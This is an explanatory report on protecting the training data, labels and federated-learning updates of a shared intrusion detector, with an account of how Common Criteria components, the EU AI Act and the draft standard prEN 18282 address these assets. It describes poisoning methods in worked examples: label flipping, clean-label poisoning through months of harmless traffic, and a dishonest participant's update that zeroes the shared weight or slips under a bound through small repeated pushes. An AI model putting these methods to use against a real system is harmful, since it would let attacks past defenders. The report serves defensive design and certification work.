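# Integrity and confidentiality of training data, labels and shared model updates as security requirements

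## Training data, labels and model updates, and how they can be attacked

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of handwritten rules. To make a program that recognises attacks on a computer network, a programmer collects records of past network traffic (the training data) and marks each one as an attack or as harmless (the labels). A training procedure then adjusts the weights, which are numbers inside a mathematical function called the model, until the model's answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows, so nobody can check that rule by reading it, and anyone who can change the examples can change the rule. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) conclude in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that, for large neural networks, defenders can essentially detect an attack on the model only from its wrong behaviour, which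 may itself be hard to notice.

Information security has long required that valuable data stay secret from people with no right to it (confidentiality) and stay correct and complete (integrity). Both are harder to ensure when the data is used to train a model. An accurate record can still cause the model to learn something harmful, and the model can reveal details of records that the model's owner never disclosed.

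### Three organisations and one detector

Suppose a hospital, a university and an electricity company each run a network, and each see only some of the attacks in circulation. They want one intrusion detector trained on data from all three, but none of them will share its traffic records, which show who communicated with whom and when. They therefore use federated learning, in which each participant keeps its data, trains the model on its own machines and sends only a model update to an aggregator, here a service company they have hired. A firm of security analysts supplies the labels for all three.

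Each organisation runs the finished detector on live traffic. The detector scores every connection, and when a score passes a threshold, the firewall blocks the sender's address for an hour without human review. Mistakes the detector learned in training therefore directly let attacks through or block legitimate senders.

### One record, from sensor to firewall

When a computer on the internet connects to a hospital's appointment website, a sensor at the edge of the hospital's network records the addresses, the times, the bytes sent each way and the number of failed logins. The hospital's network staff and whoever maintains the sensor have access to that record, but whoever controls the outside computer also influences its contents by choosing what traffic to send. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, call this capability "contribute", meaning that an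 attacker can add material to a dataset without being able to read the rest of it. They consider it unusually common and unusually damaging in AI systems.

Scripts then remove duplicates, fill gaps and turn the record into numbers. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, warns that repairing, converting or augmenting a dataset can damage the data.

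In the example, a program then labels each record by comparing it with a list of known attack patterns, and the analysts decide the doubtful cases. The analysts can change a label, as can anyone who edits the pattern list or gets hold of an analyst's account. Each label is either "attack" or "benign", so changing it takes almost no effort and leaves the traffic record untouched. Honest labelling mistakes are also common, and Berghoff and colleagues cite datasets with as many as 30% wrong labels. They recommend examining automatic labelling routines, checking the reliability of the staff who label by hand and inspecting random samples.

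During training, the hospital's machines read the record many times. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that they don't need to write to it, so the hospital can make the dataset read-only and allow changes only to the weights. Those with access are now the administrators of the machines, the suppliers of the training software and, if the hospital rents its computing, the cloud provider. The hospital then sends the aggregator an update that combines what it learned from this record with what it learned from other records.

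The finished detector does not include the record, though it may retain some trace of it, because models partly memorise their training data. Training also continues after deployment, because networks change and operators retrain detectors on recent traffic to keep up. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this practice for detectors that protect industrial control systems, and notes that an attacker can exploit it by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that the real attack later looks normal.

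### Gradients and one round of federated averaging

We can see what an update contains by shrinking the detector to a single weight, w. It takes one measurement, x, a scaled count of failed logins, and outputs w·x. An output near 1 means "attack" and one near 0 means "benign". The label, y, is 1 for an attack and 0 for benign activity. The loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, can be the squared error (w·x − y)².

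Take w = 0.5 and a record with x = 1 and y = 1. The output is 0.5 and the loss 0.25. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight rises, here 2x(w·x − y) = −1. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. Training moves the weight a small step against the gradient:

w ← w − η·g

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1 the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6. Now suppose that someone has flipped the label to 0. The gradient becomes +1 and the weight falls to 0.4, an equal step in the wrong direction. A real model works the same way with many more weights, and its gradient is a list with one entry for each.

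McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method that the three organisations use, federated averaging. The aggregator begins a round by sending the current weights to the participants. Each participant starts from those weights, takes one or more gradient steps on its own data and returns the result. The aggregator then combines the results into the next shared model:

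w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights that participant k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total across all participants. Participants with more data have more influence on the result.

Say the hospital holds 600,000 records, the university 300,000 and the electricity company 100,000. All start from w = 0.5 and take one step with η = 0.1. Their average gradients are −1, −0.5 and +0.5, so they return 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. The new shared weight is

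0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.57.

If each participant takes only one step, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the gradients. Averaging weights helps when participants take many steps before reporting back, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in experiments by McMahan and colleagues. This works only because all participants start from the same weights. When the researchers averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the combined model performed badly. When the two models shared a starting point, the combined model performed better than either one alone. The weights that the aggregator sends out therefore need as much protection as the updates it receives.

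The formula has no defence against a dishonest participant. If the electricity company returns −5.25 instead of 0.45, the shared weight becomes exactly zero and the detector ignores failed logins, even though the company holds only a tenth of the data. The company could also raise its share of the average from a tenth to a half by falsely claiming to hold 900,000 records. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates, but treated the problem as beyond the scope of their work.

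They were more concerned with privacy. They claimed that an update never contains more information than the data behind it and generally contains much less, but that some trust in the server is still necessary. In the toy detector, for example, the gradient is zero for any record with x = 0, so the aggregator can infer from a nonzero gradient that the participant saw failed logins. Their own example is a text model whose gradient can reveal exactly which words a user typed. They also had phones in mind, with far more participants than examples per participant. Three organisations with hundreds of thousands of records each are in the opposite position, with too few participants to hide any one of them.

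### What confidentiality and integrity mean here

The standard definitions of confidentiality and integrity come from the overview standard ISO/IEC 27000, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. In its final draft of March 2026, information is confidential when it is "not made available or disclosed to unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes", and integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft European standard prEN 18282, uses the same definitions.

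Confidentiality applies fairly well to training data, provided that "disclosed" includes what someone can infer from an update or a finished model. Integrity is harder to apply. Berghoff and colleagues define it as a guarantee that data "are complete and correct and have not been tampered with", which combines at least two separate claims. ETSI refers to the "integrity, or quality" of a dataset, which is broader still. For training data, it is useful to distinguish three meanings of integrity.

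- Unaltered since a given moment. The hospital computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, when it closes the dataset, and computes it again just before training. If the two match, nobody has changed the file in between. The hash carries no information about anything that happened earlier.
- From the stated source. The hospital signs the file with a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this file. It does not show that the contents are true.
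- Harmless to train on. Training on the data does not give the model behaviour that its owners would reject. This depends on the other data and on the training procedure as well as on the file, since a thousand odd records may vanish among a million and dominate among five thousand.

Data can pass the first two tests and fail the third. For example, an attacker who plans to break into the hospital in the autumn with a tool that sends requests in an unusual rhythm might spend the summer sending the appointment website harmless requests in the same rhythm. The sensor records them accurately, and the analysts correctly label them "benign" because they do no damage. The hospital hashes and signs the file, and every later check succeeds. The data also meets the ISO/IEC definition, since each record is accurate and none is missing. But if enough of these requests enter the training set, the detector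 learns to treat the rhythm as a sign of safe traffic and lets the attack through in the autumn.

NIST describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and helps to classify them. Attackers caused the service to misclassify a family of ransomware by submitting samples that were similar, but not identical, to it. The service accepts files from the public, so the attackers did not need to break into a database.

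Data can also fail an integrity check without harming the model. If a technician converts the timestamps to another format, the hash no longer matches and the signature fails, but the detector learns just as well. So a demand to "protect the integrity of training data" may mean checking that the files are unchanged, which takes seconds, or checking that the data will train the model correctly, which nobody can do in full. NIST describes poisoning aimed at particular cases as notoriously hard to defend against, and cites an impossibility result for defenses against attacks on whole subgroups of the data.

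Writers on attacks also apply "integrity" to the model's answers. NIST calls it an "integrity violation" when poisoned data makes a model fail on a few chosen inputs, and an "availability breakdown" when poisoned data ruins the model's performance overall, although the attacker tampered with the training data in both cases. Below, "integrity" refers to the data, the labels and the updates unless otherwise stated.

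### The families of attack

Some attacks change what the model learns. In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates training data or labels to change how the trained model behaves. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels, making some of them wrong. Clean-label poisoning, as in the summer of harmless requests, works without control over the labels. A backdoor attack trains the model to misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker has to act during training and again later to present the trigger. In update poisoning, which NIST treats as part of "model poisoning", the attacker directly manipulates the update that a participant sends to the aggregator.

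Other attacks extract information. Reconstruction recovers the content of training records from updates or the finished model. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, which can itself be sensitive if, for example, all the records come from patients with a rare disease. Property inference reveals facts about a dataset as a whole, such as the share of the electricity company's traffic that comes from one type of control equipment.

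Evasion and model extraction are related attacks that do not tamper with the training data. Evasion disguises an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, and model extraction copies a model by querying it. Both matter to anyone who runs a detector, but protecting training data does not by itself stop them.

### Who could attack the shared detector

Four kinds of attacker are possible in the example: an outsider with no account on any of the systems, a labeller, a participant and the aggregator. The table lists them against the assets worth protecting.

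| Asset | Who could tamper with it | Who could learn more than they should |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic records | Outsider, by sending traffic; the participant that holds them | Labeller, by keeping copies; aggregator, from updates; other participants, from the shared model |
| Labels | Labeller; the participant that stores them | Aggregator, from updates |
| Updates and declared record counts | The participant that sends them; aggregator | Aggregator |
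| Shared weights | Aggregator; any participant, through its updates | An outsider who steals a copy |
| Alarm threshold and blocking rule | Staff of the organisation that runs them | Outsider, by testing what gets blocked |

"Participant" here covers both a dishonest organisation and an honest one whose training server a criminal has taken over. The aggregator cannot tell them apart because in both cases it receives the same kind of update, sent from the organisation's address with a valid signature.

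*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of federated learning, has a similar table that lists only participants as possible data poisoners. That is too narrow for a detector that learns from live traffic, because an outsider can poison the hospital's records without being a participant. As the review explains, poisoning is hard to spot because the aggregator may not look at the raw data and honest participants differ from one another anyway. In the worked example, the electricity company was honest, but its gradient was +0.5 while the other two participants' gradients were negative.

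## How a security requirement is written so that it can be certified

A hospital can reasonably ask a supplier to "protect the training data", but no laboratory could fail a product on that requirement, because it doesn't specify which files count as training data, who might attack them or what would count as harm. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is not much more precise, since it requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity in high-risk systems.

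To make its security requirement testable, the hospital has to specify five things. The asset is the closed dataset file on its training server. The attacker is someone with an ordinary account on that server and no administrator rights. The property is that nobody has changed the file since the hospital closed it. The boundary includes the training software and the store where it keeps the file's hash, but not the operating system. In the test, an evaluator logs in with an ordinary account, changes one record and starts a training run. The product fails if the run goes ahead.

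Changing any of these points can change the verdict. For example, a product that withstands an ordinary user may fail against an administrator, who could replace both the file and its stored hash.

### The Common Criteria, step by step

The main international framework for writing and testing such requirements is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces it to 1994, when the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged several older sets of evaluation rules. By March 2021, 31 governmental organisations belonged to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates, so a vendor can sell in many countries after a single evaluation.

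Suppose a company sells software for the joint training, with a client program for each participant and a server program for the aggregator. The company first chooses the target of evaluation, the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. It might choose the client alone, or the client and the server together. Everything else becomes the "operational environment", which the company may assume behaves as it should.

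Patel (2026), a former evaluator at a US laboratory, warns in *SoK*, a study of how evaluations go wrong, that a vendor can weaken an evaluation by assigning security functions to the product's environment. A vendor might declare, for example, that the customer's directory service handles logins, and then nobody tests them. A vendor of training software could do the same by assuming that all labels are correct when they reach the product.

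Next the company describes the security problem by listing threats ("someone changes a label after an analyst has approved it"), the customer's policies ("archive the audit logs every seven days") and assumptions about the product's environment ("operators have had training"). It then sets objectives that address the problem and divides them between the product and its environment.

Two kinds of requirement follow from the objectives. Security functional requirements state what the product must do, such as detect a changed file. Security assurance requirements state what evidence the company must provide and how closely the laboratory must examine the product. These assurance requirements cover design documents, manuals, version control, testing and the search for vulnerabilities. Many countries grade this scrutiny from EAL1 to EAL7. Sun and colleagues point out that the grade measures how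 thoroughly the product was tested, and that a product with a higher grade is not necessarily safer for a given use.

When many products do the same job, a group of users or a government can write a protection profile, which sets out the requirements for the whole category. Databases, operating systems and smart cards all have protection profiles. Each vendor then writes a security target that sets out the claims for its own product, and the laboratory evaluates the product only against that document.

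The evaluation follows a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, which breaks each assurance requirement into tasks. The evaluators set up the product using the vendor's manual, run the tests, look for vulnerabilities and record the evidence for every verdict. A national certification body reviews their work. If it agrees, it issues the certificate and publishes the security target with a short report, while the laboratory's detailed report stays private.

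According to Patel, this process commonly takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The resulting certificate shows only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target. A certified product can still have vulnerabilities. Researchers defeated one certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Critics also object that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Patel draws partly on experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and makes no claim about how often each kind of failure happens.

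### The European scheme

The European Union's EUCC certification scheme is based on the Common Criteria. The consolidated regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) refers to the 2022 editions of the criteria and of the evaluation methodology, ISO/IEC 18045. In May 2026, ISO and IEC published new editions of the methodology and of the part of the criteria that covers assurance requirements.

Under the regulation, a target of evaluation can be a product, part of a product or a protection profile. A group of hospitals could therefore write a profile for joint training software and have a laboratory evaluate the profile before any vendor had a product to submit. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes supporting documents that specify methods and tools so that laboratories in different countries test in the same way.

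The scheme is young, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued its first EUCC certificates only in 2025, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The guide also describes a January 2026 European Commission proposal to extend certification from products to managed security services and to an organisation's overall security. That could matter in the running example, because the aggregator is a hired service, and a product certificate for its server program would give the hospital little information about the staff who run it.

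### Drafting requirements for the shared detector

Most functional requirements in protection profiles and security targets come from a catalogue, *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 2* (Common Criteria Maintenance Board [CCMB], 2022). The catalogue consists of standard sentences, grouped into components, with blanks for the writer of the profile or target to fill in. Each component has a code. In FDP_SDI.2, for example, F stands for "functional", DP for "user data protection", SDI for "stored data integrity" and 2 for the second component in that family. Most sentences begin "The TSF shall". TSF means the security functionality of the target of evaluation, which is all the hardware and software the target relies on to enforce the requirements.

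Before choosing a component, the requirement's author has to decide what kind of data the training set is. CCMB distinguishes user data, which has no special meaning to the security functions, from TSF data, which they use to make decisions. Traffic records in a folder are user data. If the detector is one of the evaluated security functions, its weights are TSF data, because they determine whom the firewall blocks. Training therefore produces TSF data from user data, and the catalogue has different components for protecting each. An author focused only on the finished detector may protect the weights but leave the training records unprotected.

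For the stored dataset, FDP_SDI.2 fits well. Slightly shortened, with the author's entries in italics, the requirement could read:

> FDP_SDI.2.1: The TSF shall monitor *the closed training dataset* for *changed, added or deleted records*, based on *the hash recorded when the participant closed the dataset*.<br>
> FDP_SDI.2.2: On detecting an error, the TSF shall *refuse to start training and log the name of the file*.

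The evaluator changes one record, deletes another, adds a third and substitutes last month's file, trying to train after each change. The evaluator also trains on the untouched file, because a product that rejected every file would otherwise pass. An author would normally add FCS_COP.1, the component for cryptographic operations, to specify the hash algorithm. If the records must also stay secret on disk, FDP_SDC.1 covers the confidentiality of stored data, but it does not stop someone from inferring a record from the finished model.

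Labels need a named source as well as protection against change, because a label is somebody's judgement. FDP_DAU.2, "Data Authentication with Identity of Guarantor", provides for both:

> FDP_DAU.2.1: The TSF shall be able to generate evidence of the validity of *each label together with the traffic record it belongs to*.
>
> FDP_DAU.2.2: The TSF shall enable *each participant's training software* to verify this evidence and the identity of the user who generated it.

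A digital signature could serve as the evidence. It has to cover the label and the record together, or an attacker could move a validly signed "benign" label from a harmless record to the record of an attack. The component depends on FIA_UID.1, which covers user identification, so the analysts could not all share a login, because the signature would not show which of them signed a label. The program that labels most records automatically also needs an identity, which the catalogue allows because a "user" can be a machine. To test the requirement, the evaluator would edit a label, swap two signatures and sign with an unregistered key. The training process should reject all three.

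CCMB uses "validity" to mean only that nobody has forged or fraudulently modified the information, so a false label signed by a bribed analyst still meets the requirement.

For updates in transit, the author needs FDP_UCT.1 for confidentiality and FDP_UIT.1 for integrity:

> FDP_UCT.1.1: The TSF shall enforce *the update-exchange policy* to *transmit and receive* model updates protected from unauthorized disclosure.  
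> FDP_UIT.1.1: The TSF shall enforce *the update-exchange policy* to *transmit and receive* model updates protected from *modification, deletion, insertion and replay*.  
> FDP_UIT.1.2: On receipt, the TSF shall determine whether *any of these* has occurred.

The list includes replay because an attacker who records the hospital's update in round 3 and sends it again in round 40 pulls the model back towards an old state without forging anything. To test for this, the evaluator resends an old update and checks that the server rejects it for the right reason. Patel notes that such rejections are hard to prove on an encrypted connection, because an observer sees only that the connection closed. The requirement should therefore also state that the server must log the reason.

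These two components apply only if the target of evaluation exchanges data with another *trusted* product, which the author assumes will enforce its own requirements. If the client and the server are both inside the target, the exchange is internal and the author uses the FDP_ITT family instead. If the hospital does not trust the aggregator, neither family applies, and CCMB classes the exchange as a transfer outside the target. The drafted requirement therefore protects updates from an eavesdropper on the network but does not stop the aggregator, one of the four possible attackers in the example, from studying every update it receives.

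### Where the catalogue runs out

The electricity company's malicious update of −5.25 would satisfy the transit requirement, because it arrives encrypted, unaltered and on time from the right sender. The catalogue offers a partial remedy in FDP_ITC.1, which covers importing data from outside the target and leaves a blank for extra import rules. An author could fill in the blank with a rule that the server must reject any weight more than 0.2 away from the round's starting weight of 0.5. The honest participants moved by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so they would pass, while −5.25 is 5.75 away and would fail. But the company could send 0.30 instead, which is within the limit and lowers the shared weight from 0.57 to 0.555, and it could repeat this small push in every round.

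No component in the user data class lets an author require that training on the data leave the detector fit for use. For that the author has to write an extended component. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) clarifies that an extended requirement must have the same form as those in the catalogue, and that authors of security targets, protection profiles and several other document types may define one. With an invented code, it could read:

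> FDP_TRN_EXT.1.1: Before putting new weights into use, the TSF shall run the detector on *[a sealed test set]*.
>
> FDP_TRN_EXT.1.2: The TSF shall keep the old weights if the detector misses more than *[number]* attacks or flags more than *[number]* benign connections.

An evaluator can test this by flipping a fifth of the labels in a copy of the training data, retraining and checking whether the old weights stay in place. The test gives a clear pass or fail, but the requirement is weaker than the hospital would like. The attacker who spent the summer training the detector to treat an unusual rhythm as normal would get past it, because the sealed set contains no example of the tool the attacker will use in the autumn.

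### What the catalogue asks of anomaly detectors and alarms

The Common Criteria also has components for intrusion detection, in the family FAU_SAA. FAU_SAA.1 requires a fixed set of rules. FAU_SAA.3 requires matching against single events that suggest an attack, and FAU_SAA.4 extends this to known sequences of events. Only FAU_SAA.2, "Profile based anomaly detection", involves learning. The product must keep profiles of how a group of users has behaved in the past, give each user a "suspicion rating" for departing from the pattern, and report a possible violation when the rating meets conditions that the author sets.

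The component does not fit the shared detector well, because the detector scores connections, many of them from outsiders with no account. The component also does not require the learning to be protected. In its application notes, CCMB asks the author to state which activity the profile covers and how to interpret the ratings, but not where the recorded behaviour came from, whether someone could have staged it or how quickly a profile may change.

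The notes even recommend a practice that helps a poisoner: "Anomalous activity gets integrated into the profile just like non-anomalous activity". The reason given is that people's duties change, so behaviour that looked odd four months ago may now be normal. A detector that filtered out everything odd could never adapt. This reasoning is sound for honest users, but an attacker who repeats a harmless oddity for long enough also gets it added to the profile, and a product that adds it is following the notes' recommendation.

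FAU_ARP.1, on automatic responses, is a single sentence that requires the product to take certain actions when it detects a potential violation. The author fills in the list of actions, and "Block the sender's address for an hour" would be a valid entry. The component does not limit how many legitimate senders the product may block by mistake, and it does not require a person to review the block.

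FAU_ARP.1 also formally depends on FAU_SAA.1, which covers fixed rules, and FAU_SAA.2 cannot satisfy that dependency. The notes to FAU_SAA.2 mention passing anomalies to the alarm mechanism, so CCMB seems to have had this combination in mind. Still, an author who wants a learned detector to trigger the firewall must either add a set of fixed rules or justify leaving them out.

### The objection from lists

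Patel also argues that learned components undermine the way modern protection profiles work. These profiles are precise because they use lists. A vendor claims that its product supports certain encryption methods, protocol versions and key sizes, and the evaluator tests each one. If the security target lists twelve methods and the product offers nine, the claim is false.

A learned detector has no such list. Its behaviour is a function fitted to data, and nobody can test it on every possible connection. Nor can anyone specify in advance all of its typical failures, such as those caused by disguised inputs or a change in the surrounding traffic. Patel concludes that it is unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should state, or how a prescribed test would check it.

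The objection is strong against FDP_TRN_EXT.1, which replaces "fit for use" with performance on a list of test cases. It is much weaker against the drafts for the dataset, the labels and the updates in transit, because modification, deletion, insertion and replay form a short list, and an evaluator can try each without knowing anything about the model. Unspecified failures are also not entirely new to the Common Criteria, since every product can have flaws that nobody has thought of. Patel acknowledges that the methodology contains no task for finding an unknown flaw, only a process of searching, forming hypotheses and testing them.

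Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, argue that the definition of a property such as robustness must include the method for checking it. A requirement that a detector be "robust" would then have to specify how the evaluator makes the disguised samples used to test it. They also propose certifying the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. They write that conventional certification neglects training data entirely, and they compare examining that data to assessing a programmer's experience and skills.

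The scheme was tried on a malware detector that was supposed to withstand disguised malware. The data passed because a technique for finding poisoned samples found none. The training process failed because it lacked two strengthening techniques that the scheme specified. The model failed because it was required to catch more than 95% of disguised malware samples and caught none.

A buyer might learn little from a certificate that covers only the training data. In this example, the dataset passed, but the detector still missed every disguised sample. The pass is also weaker than the property's name suggests, because the researchers defined the property as the absence of poisoned samples but showed only that one technique had flagged none. Requiring a named method makes the test repeatable and lets readers of the certificate see which method the evaluator used, but the result still does not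 cover poisoning that the method would miss.

### Certifying a model that keeps changing

A certificate applies to one version of a product. Patel describes the dilemma this creates even for ordinary software. When a vendor issues a security patch, the customer can either install it and no longer run the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. Procedures exist for extending a certificate to minor updates, but they are slower than attackers.

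Retraining makes certification much harder. If the weights are part of the certified version, every round of federated averaging leaves the three organisations with an uncertified product. If the company instead treats the weights as data that the product handles, the certificate remains valid after retraining, but it no longer covers how well the detector works.

Patel sketches two ways to certify software that changes constantly, and considers neither ready for use. A scheme could certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Both suit training data better than they suit detection. The code that checks hashes, signatures and incoming updates can stay the same for months while the weights change daily, so it would make a natural core. FDP_TRN_EXT.1 would fit a certified process, because the laboratory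 would examine the checks that every new model has to pass instead of examining each model. The hospital would still need proof that the weights it received had come through that process, and engineers use tools such as hash trees and attestation to provide it.

Anisetti and colleagues also want certification to follow a model through its life, but leave the management of such certificates to future work.

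### Testing the assets instead of the model

Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs presented a protection profile for AI systems in general at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome on 1 October 2026, according to the conference agenda (ICCC, 2026). The profile in effect addresses the objection from lists. Its abstract, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), contrasts it with current practice, in which evaluators concentrate on exploiting the model itself. Evaluators using the new profile would apply ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the AI-specific assets defined in the draft European standard prEN 18282. The profile is modular, a design that in the Common Criteria lets authors add requirements for a particular kind of product to a common base.

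In the running example, an evaluator would try to write to the hospital's dataset, take over an analyst's account, or read and alter an update on its way to the aggregator. Laboratories have done this kind of testing for decades. It doesn't require a complete description of the detector's behaviour, and the results stay useful after retraining as long as the access routes stay the same.

The approach works best against attackers who have to break in. The outsider who sends harmless requests all summer doesn't have to, nor does a participant that sends a bad update through its own valid account. The abstract doesn't list individual requirements, so it is unclear whether the profile covers these two cases. Protection also depends on how thorough the evaluation is. Patel explains that vulnerability analysis against a protection profile usually means searching public sources for known flaws and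 then testing for the weaknesses they suggest, assuming an attacker with limited time and standard equipment. An evaluator working to that level would probably miss a new poisoning technique.

Others at the conference doubted that the old methods would be enough. In the ICCC abstract *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), an official of Italy's cybersecurity agency asks whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way. ANSSI and the laboratory Serma presented a separate French proposal for products that contain AI.

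The international standards committee began preliminary work on evaluating AI in April 2024, which has led to two projects (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2025). ISO/IEC 25959 concerns how to rate the effort needed to attack deep learning. For ISO/IEC 26160, a working group has drafted guidance on applying the existing assurance requirements to AI and is considering a new class of AI-specific functional requirements. If that class covers training, authors will no longer have to invent components like FDP_TRN_EXT.1.

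### Whether any certificate covers training data

It is unclear whether any existing certificate covers training data. Anisetti and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no certification scheme for machine learning was available, and AI-specific requirements were still in draft in 2026. But a vendor can already use FDP_SDI.2 to certify that its product detects changes to a stored dataset, and such a certificate could exist without "AI" in its title.

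National rules can restrict which requirements a vendor may add. The United States requires "exact conformance", which, according to CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 1* (2022), prohibits an evaluation from going beyond the scope of the profile it claims to follow. A vendor there cannot add a requirement about training data to an evaluation under an existing network equipment profile until the profile's writers add it to the profile.

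A buyer can read a product's published security target to check whether the certification covers protection of the training data. The training data must be listed as an asset, fall inside the boundary, and have at least one functional requirement that applies to it. If the training data appears only under the assumptions, the laboratory did not test its protection.

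## What laws, standards and official guidance require

A vendor that certifies its training software under the Common Criteria usually does so voluntarily and has considerable control over what it claims. Legislators, standards bodies and security agencies have also written about protecting training data. Their texts differ in whether they are binding and whether an outside tester could demonstrate noncompliance. Most discuss "data" in general, while few mention labels and even fewer mention the updates that participants send to an aggregator.

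### Articles 15 and 10 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and its main provision on tampering with training data is Article 15(5). According to the European Commission's online copy of the law, *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" manipulated training data (data poisoning), manipulated pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

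The paragraph alone is too vague to test compliance against, because "where appropriate" lets a provider argue that a missing measure was unnecessary. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity.

The phrase "third parties" is hard to apply to joint training. The outsider who sends the hospital harmless requests all summer is clearly a third party. The electricity company is not clearly one, because it takes part by agreement and sends its malicious update through its own account. The sentence on data poisoning could be read to cover attacks on the training data no matter who carries them out. That reading seems more sensible, but the wording is ambiguous.

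The Act also uses "model poisoning" more narrowly than NIST does, to mean tampering with pre-trained components used in training, such as a downloaded model that the three organisations start from. A participant's update in round 12 is not a pre-trained component in the usual sense, although the shared weights at the start of the round arguably are.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which covers data governance and includes the amendments of July 2026, requires a provider's data practices to address the origin of the data and operations such as "annotation, labelling, cleaning". Datasets must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". This requirement is close to the ISO/IEC definition of integrity as accuracy and completeness, but it appears in an article about data quality, separate from the one about attacks.

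The split is awkward in practice. Suppose an inspector finds that 18,000 of the hospital's 600,000 labels are wrong. The problem belongs under Article 10 if tired analysts made honest mistakes, but under Article 15(5) if a criminal bribed one of them. The dataset and the damage to the detector look the same in both cases. Machine-learning researchers tend not to make this distinction. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes robustness research as covering unwanted changes in a model's outputs from both adversarial and non-adversarial causes, including causes in the training data. The Act, by contrast, covers errors and faults in one paragraph of Article 15 and attacks in the next.

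Under Article 10, a provider can meet the quality criteria for each dataset separately or for a combination of datasets. This suits federated learning because the three organisations would not have to pool their records just to show that the combined data is representative.

### Who has to comply, and from when

These duties probably would not apply to the shared detector, even to the electricity company's copy. The high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act include safety components in the supply of electricity, but under recital 55 of the original Act, a component used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, supports this reading. Its recitals limit safety functions to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A detector that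 only blocks network addresses is hard to fit into that description, though one that could also trip circuit breakers at a substation would be more likely to qualify.

For systems that do qualify, the amendment moved the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the EU product safety laws in Annex I. The recitals cite delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

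Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can supply more units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. The recital refers to significant changes to the design and does not mention retraining. A provider could claim that a detector with entirely new weights still has its old design, and the product would then stay exempt even if the new weights were poisoned.

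Even after the dates pass, few providers will face an independent test before they sell. Outside bodies have a role in assessing some AI covered by product safety law, but among the uses listed in Annex III of the European Union regulation, they currently have one only for biometric systems. Providers of other Annex III systems assess themselves, though authorities can still investigate afterwards.

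### The five kinds of measure in prEN 18282

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to turn Article 15(5) into requirements that a provider can follow. It applies to high-risk systems, but others, including the three organisations, may adopt it voluntarily. The full draft is for sale, from €149.80 in CEN-CENELEC's German listing. The opening pages are public and contain the table of contents, the guiding principles and many of the definitions.

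The draft's chapter on measures takes the Act's five problems in turn, with a heading under each problem for each of the five kinds of measure. CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. It defines "control" as limiting or containing the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. In everyday language, preventing an attack means stopping it from succeeding, responding means acting once someone has noticed it, and resolving means removing the cause or the damage.

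The table applies these ideas to the shared detector. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

| Measure | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Confidentiality attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Only named analysts can change labels | The server accepts updates only from registered participants | The aggregator receives only the sum of the updates |
| Detect | A second analyst relabels a random sample | The server flags an update far from the others | An alarm sounds when one account queries the detector thousands of times |
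| Respond | Staff stop training on the suspect batch | Staff suspend the participant | Staff lock the account |
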